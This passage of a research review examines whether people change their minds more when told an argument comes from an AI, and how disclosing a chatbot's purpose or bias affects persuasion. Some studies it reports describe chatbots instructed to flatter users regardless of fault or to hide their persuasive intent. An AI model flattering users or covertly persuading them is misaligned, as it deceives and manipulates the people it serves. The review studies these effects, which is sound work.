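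Studies that measure perceived bias directly give mixed results. *Machine Authorship In Situ*, an experiment with 355 people, found that readers considered news more objective when they thought a machine had written it, but saw the machine as less expert than a human writer. Waddell describes an experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman in which readers saw news about abortion as less hostile to their side when it had an automated byline, because the source seemed less biased.

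Waddell's own experiment found no such advantage. Participants read a story about the weather or the stock market under the byline of either a human reporter or an algorithm. Some versions only reported figures, while others added a contested interpretation, such as crediting President Biden's policies for a rise in the market. On a seven-point scale, the average bias rating was 3.11 under the algorithm's byline and 3.22 under the human's, not a significant difference. If people turn to machines to escape partisanship, the byline should have mattered more in the contested versions, but it didn't. Readers also rated stories as more authentic and trustworthy under the human's byline.

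One reason the effects are small is that many readers don't notice a byline. Only about half of Waddell's participants could recall who had written the article unless the instructions had told them beforehand. But when the instructions had told them, they trusted the algorithm's article less, so paying more attention to the label doesn't seem to increase trust in the algorithm.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* compared advice from a nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT, and found no significant difference in how politically biased people thought it was. People typically said the advice wasn't politically biased at all. An AI can't gain much by seeming neutral when people already consider the human neutral.

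### Fact-checks and political campaigns

A fact-check is closer to an argument than most news is, because it tells some readers they are wrong. In *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, Moon and Kahlor (2025) studied whether seeing AI as impartial leads people to judge fact-checks with less political bias. They report that the AI label was important.

Two other experiments suggest that the advantage holds mainly among progressives. The 370 participants, social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom, saw posts about divisive issues such as immigration and vaccines, some with a fact-check from an AI or a human. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), the AI's fact-checks generally did more than the human ones to reduce belief in false news, but conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the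 reputation of the news source.

This is hard to explain if AI helps by removing suspicion of human motives. In the United States, conservatives are more likely than progressives to think that fact-checkers are biased, so they should have gained more from an impartial machine. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, suggests that progressives trust the technology, while conservatives trust humans because people are familiar and predictable. Conservatives might also suspect that the AI shares its developers' politics, in which case replacing the human fact-checker wouldn't remove their suspicion of bias.

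The person or organisation using a machine can also have an obvious stake. *Machine Authorship In Situ* found that using a machine writer made news seem more objective at a more trusted news organisation. At a less trusted one, it made the writer seem even less trustworthy and less expert.

Political campaigns have a still clearer interest in what people believe. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) compared campaign outreach by AI and by humans in the United States and the United Kingdom. In both countries, the riskier people considered AI, the more its use made them want to avoid the campaign in future. Americans who saw AI as riskier also tended to see AI outreach as more of a threat to their freedom, the feeling that provokes reactance. For these people, using AI seems to have added to the pressure.

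### Bad offers and fair decisions

People also consider motives when they receive an offer. Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek, who also worked on the experiments with Lu, studied this in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human!* (2023). When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more likely to accept it from an AI than from a person, and were more satisfied afterwards. When it was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a person. Customers thought the AI had weaker intentions, good or bad, so they didn't blame it for greed or credit it with generosity.

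This explanation fits an experiment by Vijayakumar and colleagues, in which people accepted a 10-cent offer more often when it came from an AI. The researchers favoured a different explanation, that people expect AI to be rational. If the first explanation is right, an AI should have no advantage when people have reason to expect kindness from a human. For example, someone who needs more time to pay a bill might prefer to ask a person, who could take pity on them.

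*Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* found a similar pattern in decisions about who should receive scarce resources. Participants thought that an AI would be more impartial than a person, yet most wanted a person to decide. That preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. People may therefore value impartiality most when they expect a person to be against them, as readers of a political opponent's argument often do.

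Garvey and colleagues also found that customers saw stronger intentions in an AI when it was made more humanlike. A more humanlike AI may therefore get more credit for a good offer, but people can also more easily suspect it of wanting something.

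## Do people change their minds more when told the arguer is an AI?

People can feel less judged by a machine, consider it unbiased and say they are willing to hear it out without changing their beliefs. In each of three experiments, one language model argued with all the participants, but some were told it was an AI and others that it was a human. The AI label never produced significantly more belief change than the human label, and in one experiment it produced much less.

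### An AI or an expert

Boissin and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. People who didn't believe one described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then tried to talk each person out of the belief in a two-round chat. The researchers randomly introduced the model as either an AI or an "expert". Separately, they instructed it to write either in a neutral style or like a human.

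Among the 955 people in the final analysis, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style significantly affected the size of the drop.

This result could mean that the label has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Boissin and colleagues therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two statistical models. One model predicted people's final confidence from only their initial confidence and the type of belief. The other also included the label, the writing style and how these might combine. The data were about 518,000 times as likely under the simpler model.

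That is overwhelming evidence for the simpler model, but much weaker evidence about the label alone. The larger model had six extra terms: one for the label, one for the style, and four for combinations of label, style and type of belief. Each term that doesn't improve a model's predictions counts against it, and these penalties multiply. If all six terms were equally unhelpful, each would contribute a factor of about 9, because 9 to the sixth power is about 531,000. A factor of 9 is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the label doesn't matter.

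An experiment can also miss a real label effect if people don't believe the label. The label "expert" implies a human without saying so. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly took their partner for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. If only the 45% believed they were talking to a human, a true difference of 4 points between the labels would have shown up as less than 2. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference after excluding the people who suspected an AI, but they couldn't identify any doubters among the 34%.

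More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%). If the extra dropouts were people who disliked having a human correct them, those who stayed would be easier to persuade, and the expert label would look more effective than it was. The researchers checked this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original belief, and the difference between the labels was still not significant. But this check could not have changed the result much. If the people who finished moved 10 points in both groups, counting the dropouts as unmoved would give averages of about 5.3 points for the expert group and 5.7 for the AI group.

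Boissin and colleagues conclude that the model's facts and evidence changed people's minds, and that a human who could present the same facts as calmly should be as persuasive. Their results also fit a more complicated explanation, in which people find it easier to concede to a machine but give more weight to an expert, and the two effects cancel out.

### Arguing about COVID-19

Ballot and colleagues expected people to change their minds more when told the arguer was an AI, because they would feel less pressure from a machine, worry less about losing face and consider it more neutral. They also suspected that earlier experiments had used topics too remote for these effects to matter. The most common topic in the original study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand was the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

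Ballot and colleagues recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Each participant described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against it over three rounds, in the same human-like tone for everyone. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, the researchers invented backstories, added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

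| Group | Average change in confidence | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | −12.94 | −13.76 |
| AI label | −7.06 | −7.88 |
| Control | +0.82 | |

People's confidence in their beliefs rose by 0.82 points in the control group, fell by 7.06 points in the AI-label group, and fell by 12.94 points in the human-label group. The AI-label group therefore ended 7.88 points lower than it probably would have without the conversation, and the human-label group ended 13.76 points below the control group. The gap between the two labels is 5.88 points (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). Confidence fell about 1.8 times as far when people thought they were arguing with a human.

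The gap was less clear in how many people went from belief to doubt. After the conversation, 18% of the human-label group and 12% of the AI-label group rated their confidence below the midpoint of the scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, who doubted that their partner was human. The approximately 180 who remained may have been more trusting, and therefore easier for anyone to persuade. The researchers did not screen the AI-label group in the same way. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers had no measure of how trusting anyone was. All the participants had agreed beforehand to take part in studies that might deceive them, which may explain why so many were suspicious.

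By a rough calculation, including the 87 excluded people would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had moved as far as the AI-label group did, and to less than 2 if they hadn't moved at all. The gap would disappear only if they had finished about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory than they started. The exclusions could therefore explain much of the human label's lead, but including these people would be unlikely to put the AI label ahead.

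### Why the human label did better

After the conversation, participants rated their partner and their own reactions on seven-point scales. Those told their partner was an AI rated it as less neutral (d = 0.52) and felt a greater threat to their freedom (d = 0.26) and to their face (d = 0.24). They did not report significantly more or less counterarguing, and they saw the AI as no less of a competitor than the human. None of the advantages Ballot and colleagues had predicted for the AI appeared.

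In a mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap in belief change between the labels. The human label raised neutrality ratings by 0.68 points, and each extra point went with a further 5.65-point fall in confidence, which multiplies to about 3.8 points of the gap. Neither threat to face nor threat to freedom reliably explained any of the gap.

This supports the idea that people are more easily persuaded by someone they see as neutral, but here they saw the human as the neutral one. A student or trainee social worker has no obvious interest in what a stranger thinks about COVID-19, whereas people who distrust the official account of the pandemic may suspect that a technology company has trained its chatbot to repeat it. Ballot and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants saw the AI as unusually biased or these particular humans as unusually neutral.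 They also collected the neutrality ratings after the argument, so people may have judged their partner neutral because they had already been persuaded.

The face measure also has a problem. Its questions were about whether the replies had undermined people's sense of self-worth or made them feel less unique, which concerns how people see themselves more than embarrassment in front of someone else.

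The AI's tone may have made it less persuasive. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply to sound more human, which made the replies less polite. People may accept bluntness from a trainee journalist but find it strange in a chatbot. Ballot and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like style made no difference under either label.

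### A stranger who disagrees

An expert is a hard comparison for an AI, because people have good reason to defer to experts. *Artificial Influence?* reports an experiment that also included an ordinary person in the comparison. The 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treatment group talked with GPT-4o for up to five rounds, but the researchers told each of them that they were talking to either ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

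In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), people became less certain of their belief whichever label the arguer was given, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. One participant began by believing that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and ended by choosing the statement that there was none. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label reduced certainty significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not.

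People were not significantly more persuaded when told the arguer was ChatGPT than when told it was a fellow respondent. This is the most relevant comparison for the claim that people yield more readily to a machine, because the fellow respondent had no special authority and any reluctance to lose to another person should have shown up here. Lu and colleagues found that people also tend to think ChatGPT knows more than a stranger in a survey, which should have given the AI a further advantage. People who considered AI more objective or knowledgeable were not moved more by the ChatGPT label either. The result doesn't rule out a small advantage, but it doesn't support the idea that the lack of a human rival is a large part of why these conversations work.

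The expert's success also doesn't prove that people change their minds more for an expert than for an AI, because the two labels can differ little from each other even when only one of them differs significantly from the fellow respondent.

### Guessing that the opponent was an AI

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They assigned people a side in a ten-minute debate and told them to be as persuasive as possible. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Those who guessed AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 83%.

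The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the people who thought they had faced a human reached a certain level of agreement, odds 37% higher would mean that about 58% of those who thought they had faced an AI did.

Salvi and colleagues suggest two explanations, and the correlation can't distinguish between them. People may concede more easily without a human opponent, or good arguments may make them suspect an AI. Participants might even have noticed that their opinion had shifted and taken that as a sign that their opponent was an AI.

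The problem is worse because people who had faced GPT-4 recognised it about three times in four. Many of those who guessed AI had therefore read GPT-4's arguments, and any advantage of those arguments would look like an effect of believing the opponent was an AI. In debates between two humans, people's guesses were no better than chance, and nearly half thought their opponent was an AI. Looking only at these debates would remove the difference between GPT-4 and human opponents, but human opponents would still differ in skill, and an unusually fluent debater might be both more persuasive and easier to mistake for a machine.

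The three chat experiments avoided this problem by assigning the label at random, and they found no advantage for the AI label. This makes it more likely that the arguments led to the guesses in the study by Salvi and colleagues. But a chat in which a program corrects a mistaken belief is less of a contest than a timed debate, and people might mind losing to a human only when they are trying to win. Testing that would require assigning the labels at random in a debate.

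The guesses explain little of GPT-4's success. When the model received personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, people had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than when they debated another human. Adjusting for their guesses reduced this to 70%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds, but the interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal details helped.

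### Written messages

Unlike a chat, a written message can be the same for every reader. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They said the author was an "expert AI model" or a "policy expert", or named no author. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100.

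The 1.04-point gap in favour of the human label was not significant, but its confidence interval suggests that any advantage for the AI label is small. The interval runs from a disadvantage of nearly 3 points for the AI label to an advantage of 0.80 points, which is about a twelfth of the messages' total effect.

Other analyses also suggested that the AI label made people less persuaded. After excluding 86 people who hadn't believed the label, Gallegos and colleagues found a disadvantage of 1.82 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label, a significant difference. However, the AI label made almost no difference compared with naming no author (0.11 points).

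These results are weak evidence about whether people find it easier to give way to an AI, because most participants had no firm view to abandon. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views about, so that the messages would have room to persuade. Someone with no opinion on research into cooling the climate can adopt one without admitting a mistake. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have made it more persuasive than an ordinary label would.

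*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading article written by AI influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. A warning beforehand lowered their general trust in information from AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. How much people say they trust a type of source may therefore be a poor guide to how much a particular text affects them.

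Labelling a bot as an AI also made little difference to how many different arguments people raised in group discussions. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that introduced arguments nobody had mentioned into online discussions about whether healthcare should use AI. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, groups with a bot labelled as an AI moderator raised an average of 16.6 different arguments, compared with 17.4 in groups whose moderator had no AI label. Individual participants did not use significantly fewer arguments when the bot carried the label. But people can repeat an argument without accepting it, so these counts measure engagement rather than persuasion.

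### When the argument is bad

Most of the messages in these experiments relied on facts and evidence, which may persuade people no matter who presents them. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested what happens when the reasoning is poor. They asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One of the fallacious comments argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers varied only the comments' stated source.

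| Stated source | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None given | 2.40 |

People rated the sound comments about the same under every label, but the human label made bad arguments seem considerably more logical. The AI label gave results close to those with no label, which suggests that people were unusually lenient towards humans rather than unusually hard on AI. Participants also finished about three minutes sooner when the label named a human as the main author, perhaps because they checked the reasoning less carefully.

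The participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and were looking for errors, so the difference might be smaller in everyday reading. They also judged the logic of the comments without reporting whether they agreed with them. Still, the result points away from the idea that people are less critical of arguments from a machine, since the participants were, if anything, less critical of those from other humans.

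The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which labelling a health correction as written by AI made it less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. Weak arguments may depend on the goodwill that readers extend to a human author.

### Health authorities, experts and ordinary users

Health researchers have often compared AI with institutions or professionals. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, showed 543 people in China a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The researchers attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission, or to an unspecified online source. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed the vaccine was safe in pregnancy.

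Belief was 0.41 points higher when the correction came from the health commission than when it came from the chatbot, and no higher with the chatbot than with the unspecified source. Xu and colleagues didn't measure beliefs beforehand, so the experiment can show which label led to higher belief but not how much anyone changed their mind. The result shows that official authority raised belief more than an AI's apparent knowledge did. The experiment can't show whether people avoid conceding to a human, because a government commission isn't a person they could lose an argument to.

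Among 480 smokers in the United States, Chang and colleagues found that messages about the dangers of smoking seemed more credible when people thought human experts, rather than AI, had produced them. The label did not affect how much smokers mentally argued back, how threatened their freedom felt, how risky they thought smoking was or whether they intended to quit. The lack of an effect on quitting is uninformative, because the messages did not significantly increase intentions to quit under either label. The other results are more useful, because telling smokers to stop can make them feel pressured and resist, and the AI label did not reduce that reaction.

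An AI may be more persuasive than an ordinary social media user. In an experiment with 1,576 parents, Burston, Sun and colleagues tested corrections of a false claim about vaccines against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The corrections came from either a bot or another user. Parents who saw a simple correction from the bot had more accurate beliefs than a control group that had not seen the false claim, but parents who saw the same kind of correction from a user did not. Each group was compared only with the control group, so this doesn't establish that the bot was more persuasive than the user. But we would expect this result if people think a bot knows more than a stranger does.

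### What the pooled results add

The largest meta-analysis on this question, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally persuasive overall. AI had less influence than humans on what people intended to do, but the two did not differ significantly in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour.

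According to Chang and colleagues, Huang and Wang's meta-analysis found that AI influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in two-way communication, such as live chats. If people conceded arguments to AI more readily because they dislike losing to a human, AI's advantage should be larger in conversations, where people can lose an argument. However, the meta-analysis appeared in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so most of its evidence probably concerns simpler systems, such as virtual assistants and programs that write news reports.

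The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. But it provides little evidence about the effect of telling people the arguer is an AI, because much of its data comes from people who didn't know which they were dealing with. The results also varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected differences between the studies rather than chance.

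Research on consumers shows a modest preference for humans over AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. It also found that the aversion was smaller in studies that more closely resembled real life, so artificial experiments may exaggerate it. These studies cover many responses besides persuasion, and someone who would rather not buy from an AI may still find its argument convincing.

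### Why the experiments disagree

The table lists the experiments that randomly assigned the label and measured a belief or a policy opinion. It leaves out comparisons with unlabelled messages.

| Experiment | Subject | Human source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other dubious beliefs | Expert | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or social worker in training | Human label more persuasive |
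| *Artificial Influence?* | False or unsupported beliefs | Fellow respondent | No significant difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No significant difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Flu vaccine in pregnancy | Health authority | Human institution more persuasive |

The choice of human source explains some of this. People may defer to a health authority because it is accountable for its advice, and to an expert because of their training, but neither reason applies to a fellow respondent. However, the choice of source can't explain why Ballot and colleagues got a different result from Boissin and colleagues. An expert should be harder for an AI to match than a student, yet the AI was as persuasive as the expert and less persuasive than the student and the other two.

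Ballot and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the topic. People care more about their health than about who shot Kennedy, and may examine the source more closely when they have more at stake. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a related explanation from an analysis of 163 studies. In this account, whether people prefer AI or humans depends on how capable they think the AI is and how much they think the task calls for personal treatment. Someone who fears that a vaccine will harm them may want a partner who understands their situation. But AI isn't always at a disadvantage on health topics. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the label had no effect on smokers' sense of risk.

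Attitudes may also have changed between the experiments. Ballot and colleagues, who used a newer model, suggest that disappointing experiences, critical news coverage and worries about manipulation had made people more cautious about AI by then. That would explain why their participants saw the AI as less neutral, while Lu and colleagues' participants saw it as less biased than a human. Because the topics and the date both changed, we can't tell from these two experiments which mattered. Testing both sets of topics at the same time, with the same human labels, would separate the effect of topic from the effect of date.

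Some of the apparent conflict arises because Lu and colleagues mostly measured receptiveness rather than belief change. But they also asked whether people would share the message, as Gallegos and colleagues did, and only Lu and colleagues found an advantage for the AI. The choice of human source may also explain the difference, since Gallegos and colleagues compared the AI with a policy expert rather than an influencer or an advocacy group.

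Participants also usually meet the AI for the first time in the experiment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that in ordinary use, people talk to the same service over long periods and form expectations of it. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year might accept its corrections more readily than these experiments suggest, or less readily if they have caught it in enough mistakes.

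The human labels were artificial too, because participants thought they were typing to a stranger who didn't know them and would never see them again. They could back down without losing much face. If people concede more easily to a machine mainly because they want to keep their standing with people they know, such as the friend who argued for the driving charge, comparing an AI with an anonymous stranger would miss most of the effect. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that they will meet their partner afterwards. If fear of losing face holds people back, participants who think their partner is human should change their minds less when they expect to meet.

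## What happens when people learn that the AI has a purpose or a side?

Suppose the man who discussed the driving charge with a chatbot learns that the campaign for the charge runs the chatbot. If he had listened because it seemed to have no stake in his opinion, he should become harder to persuade, even though its arguments are the same and he always knew it was a machine.

Experiments that reveal a chatbot's purpose test this idea more directly than experiments that only change whether the arguer is labeled human or AI. Changing that label can affect whether the arguer seems to have a stake, but also how knowledgeable it seems and how embarrassing it would be to concede. If everyone knows they are talking to the same AI and only some learn its purpose, the fact that it is a machine can't explain why one group changed its views less.

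Researchers have told people either that an AI has a purpose, meaning that someone set it up to change people's minds, or that it has a side, meaning that its answers lean towards one political party. A lean can come from the AI's training data without anyone intending to persuade. People who learn of a purpose or a side may suspect that the AI has a stake, though neither is quite the same as having one.

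### Showing people the instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with an OpenAI model in late July 2026. Each person rated a policy, exchanged at least two rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence, and then rated the policy again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They used 60 policies on which AI had been unusually persuasive in earlier research, so that there would be plenty of influence to reduce.

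One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first read a card explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to mention that it was trying to persuade them. This card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. The chatbot wasn't given any information about which card a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments.

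| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | People who wrote that they disagreed | People who knew they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 | 7.1% | 98% |
| AI notice | 13.1 | 7.5% | 99% |
| AI notice with purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% | 99% |

The AI notice made almost no difference. After adjustment for people's initial opinions, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points, well within the equivalence test's margin. Revealing the purpose and instructions cut the shift roughly in half, an adjusted reduction of 6.83 points compared with the AI notice alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26).

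People who knew the purpose also argued back more. They scored about half a point higher on a seven-point measure of counterarguing, which covered, for example, whether they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this after people had given their final opinion, so some may have reported more counterarguing because they knew they hadn't been persuaded. But people who knew the purpose also expressed more disagreement in their messages during the chat. Reactance typically involves both counterarguing and anger, but they were not significantly angrier.

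Almost everyone in every group knew they were talking to an AI. In the group that saw no notice, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Most people therefore learned nothing new from the AI notice, and the experiment can't show whether a human would have been more or less persuasive.

The card about the chatbot's purpose also told people several things at once, including that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and had been ordered to hide it. People may have objected more to the order than to the attempt, so a chatbot that openly said it was arguing for a policy might have lost less of its influence.

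The results also raise doubts about whether people were open to the chatbot because they thought it had no purpose. Even those who saw no notice scored about 4.6 out of 7 on a measure of whether they had recognized an attempt to persuade them. Many seem to have recognized the attempt and been persuaded anyway. They may still have assumed the chatbot had nothing to gain, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

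Some influence also remained after the full disclosure. About a fifth of the people who saw the card about the chatbot's purpose didn't correctly recall that purpose afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.57 points among people who took it in. That would still leave a shift of 4 or 5 points among people who knew the chatbot's purpose.

### A warning about AI in general

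Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about AI persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. An AI tried to change participants' views on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions, such as whether murderers should receive the death penalty. Beforehand, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning did not mention hidden instructions.

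Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, and one that also told people which answer the AI would argue for reduced it by 3.50. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing the chatbot's exact goal or learning that it has orders to hide it.

The 48% figure is less certain than it looks. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change without a warning. This comparison is rough because the two averages may weight the experiments differently. The AI mostly argued against people's initial positions, and people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again. If some of the 8.42 points came from this tendency,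 the warning removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than this calculation suggests.

The warning also said that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, so people may have doubted the AI's accuracy as well as its motives. But their overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so they seem to have become more careful about the argument they read without becoming much more suspicious of AI in general.

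### Telling people that the AI favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison told people that an AI had a political side. Each of the 2,144 US participants held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed not to deceive anyone and argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

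Before the chat, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. All this information was true, but the researchers chose different facts for Republicans and Democrats. Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

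| What people saw before the chat | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 |
| Warning about training data and Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the correction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), so people who received it still changed their minds nearly three-quarters as much as those who saw a blank screen. The warning about training data alone reduced the correction by 23%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22.1% abandoned it entirely after the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% after a blank screen.

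The warning about training data said that ChatGPT might "inadvertently" reflect one side's views, which gave people no reason to think that anyone was trying to mislead them. Alice Eagly and her colleagues called this knowledge bias. The information about Altman suggested that someone with political interests was behind the system, but adding it made little difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The results suggest that people discount an AI they think has a distorted picture of the world, whether or not they suspect a motive. They are better evidence that perceived neutrality matters than that having a stake does.

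Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the notice about bias in general. Naming a direction hadn't mattered in the experiment by Orchinik and Rand, perhaps because their general message warned people about manipulation, while the general notice used by DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as something that remains despite efforts to remove it. People may see no need to resist an AI until they think that someone could be using it against them or that it leans away from their side.

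DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare pairs of chat transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they dismissed the AI's points without engaging with them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who were told about the chatbot's purpose also sent slightly more messages than those who saw no notice. But both experiments required participants to chat for a minimum number of rounds, and outside a study, a suspicious person might close the window.

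None of these experiments had people argue with a human, which would be the best way to test whether AI is more persuasive because it seems to have no stake. Researchers could tell some people that a human canvasser had instructions to change their opinion, and tell others the same about a chatbot. If people are more open to AI because they assume it has no stake, the disclosure should reduce the chatbot's influence more than the canvasser's, since people already expect a canvasser to want something.

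### Why a warning about flattery had less effect

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter people and agree with them even when those people are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

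Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, or that it was an AI that might agree with them even when they were wrong. The strongest version added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

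The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and consider it slightly less objective. But people who saw a warning felt about as sure that they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and they were not significantly more willing to repair the relationship.

The warnings may still have had a small but useful effect on how right people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of d = 0.15 would be large enough to matter. With the strongest warning, the estimated reduction was 0.09, and the confidence interval included reductions of up to 0.20. But the estimate is well below the effect of revealing the chatbot's purpose in the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (d = 0.25) or of the stronger partisan warning (d = 0.22). The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter,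 so it can't show how much the flattery influenced people without a warning.

The difference may come from whose side the chatbot was on. People who hear that an AI is meant to change their opinion have a reason to look for flaws in its arguments. Those who hear that it may agree with them too readily have less appetite for this, because they would be looking for flaws in the case for their own side. But if warnings provoke resistance only when the AI disagrees with people, revealing the chatbot's purpose should have increased counterarguing mostly among people who opposed the policy it argued for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant sign of this, though agreeing with a policy is much less personal than wanting to be in the right in a quarrel with a friend.

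Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings such as being understood and cared for. Their warnings didn't significantly reduce those feelings. They also cite research on humans in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. If they are right, people can correctly judge that a chatbot is biased in their favour and still feel better about what they did.

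They also suggest that people believed the warning but thought it applied to others. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, describing what language models "can" do, yet it reduced persuasion. But people may find it easier to accept that an AI could mislead them about housing policy than that they need its approval.

The banner also said only that the chatbot "may" agree, although the researchers had told it to take the person's side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the actual instructions. A fairer comparison would be to tell people that the chatbot had been instructed to defend them whatever they had done. If that still didn't affect how right they felt, flattery itself would be a more likely explanation than a weak warning.

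### Do people still see AI as neutral?

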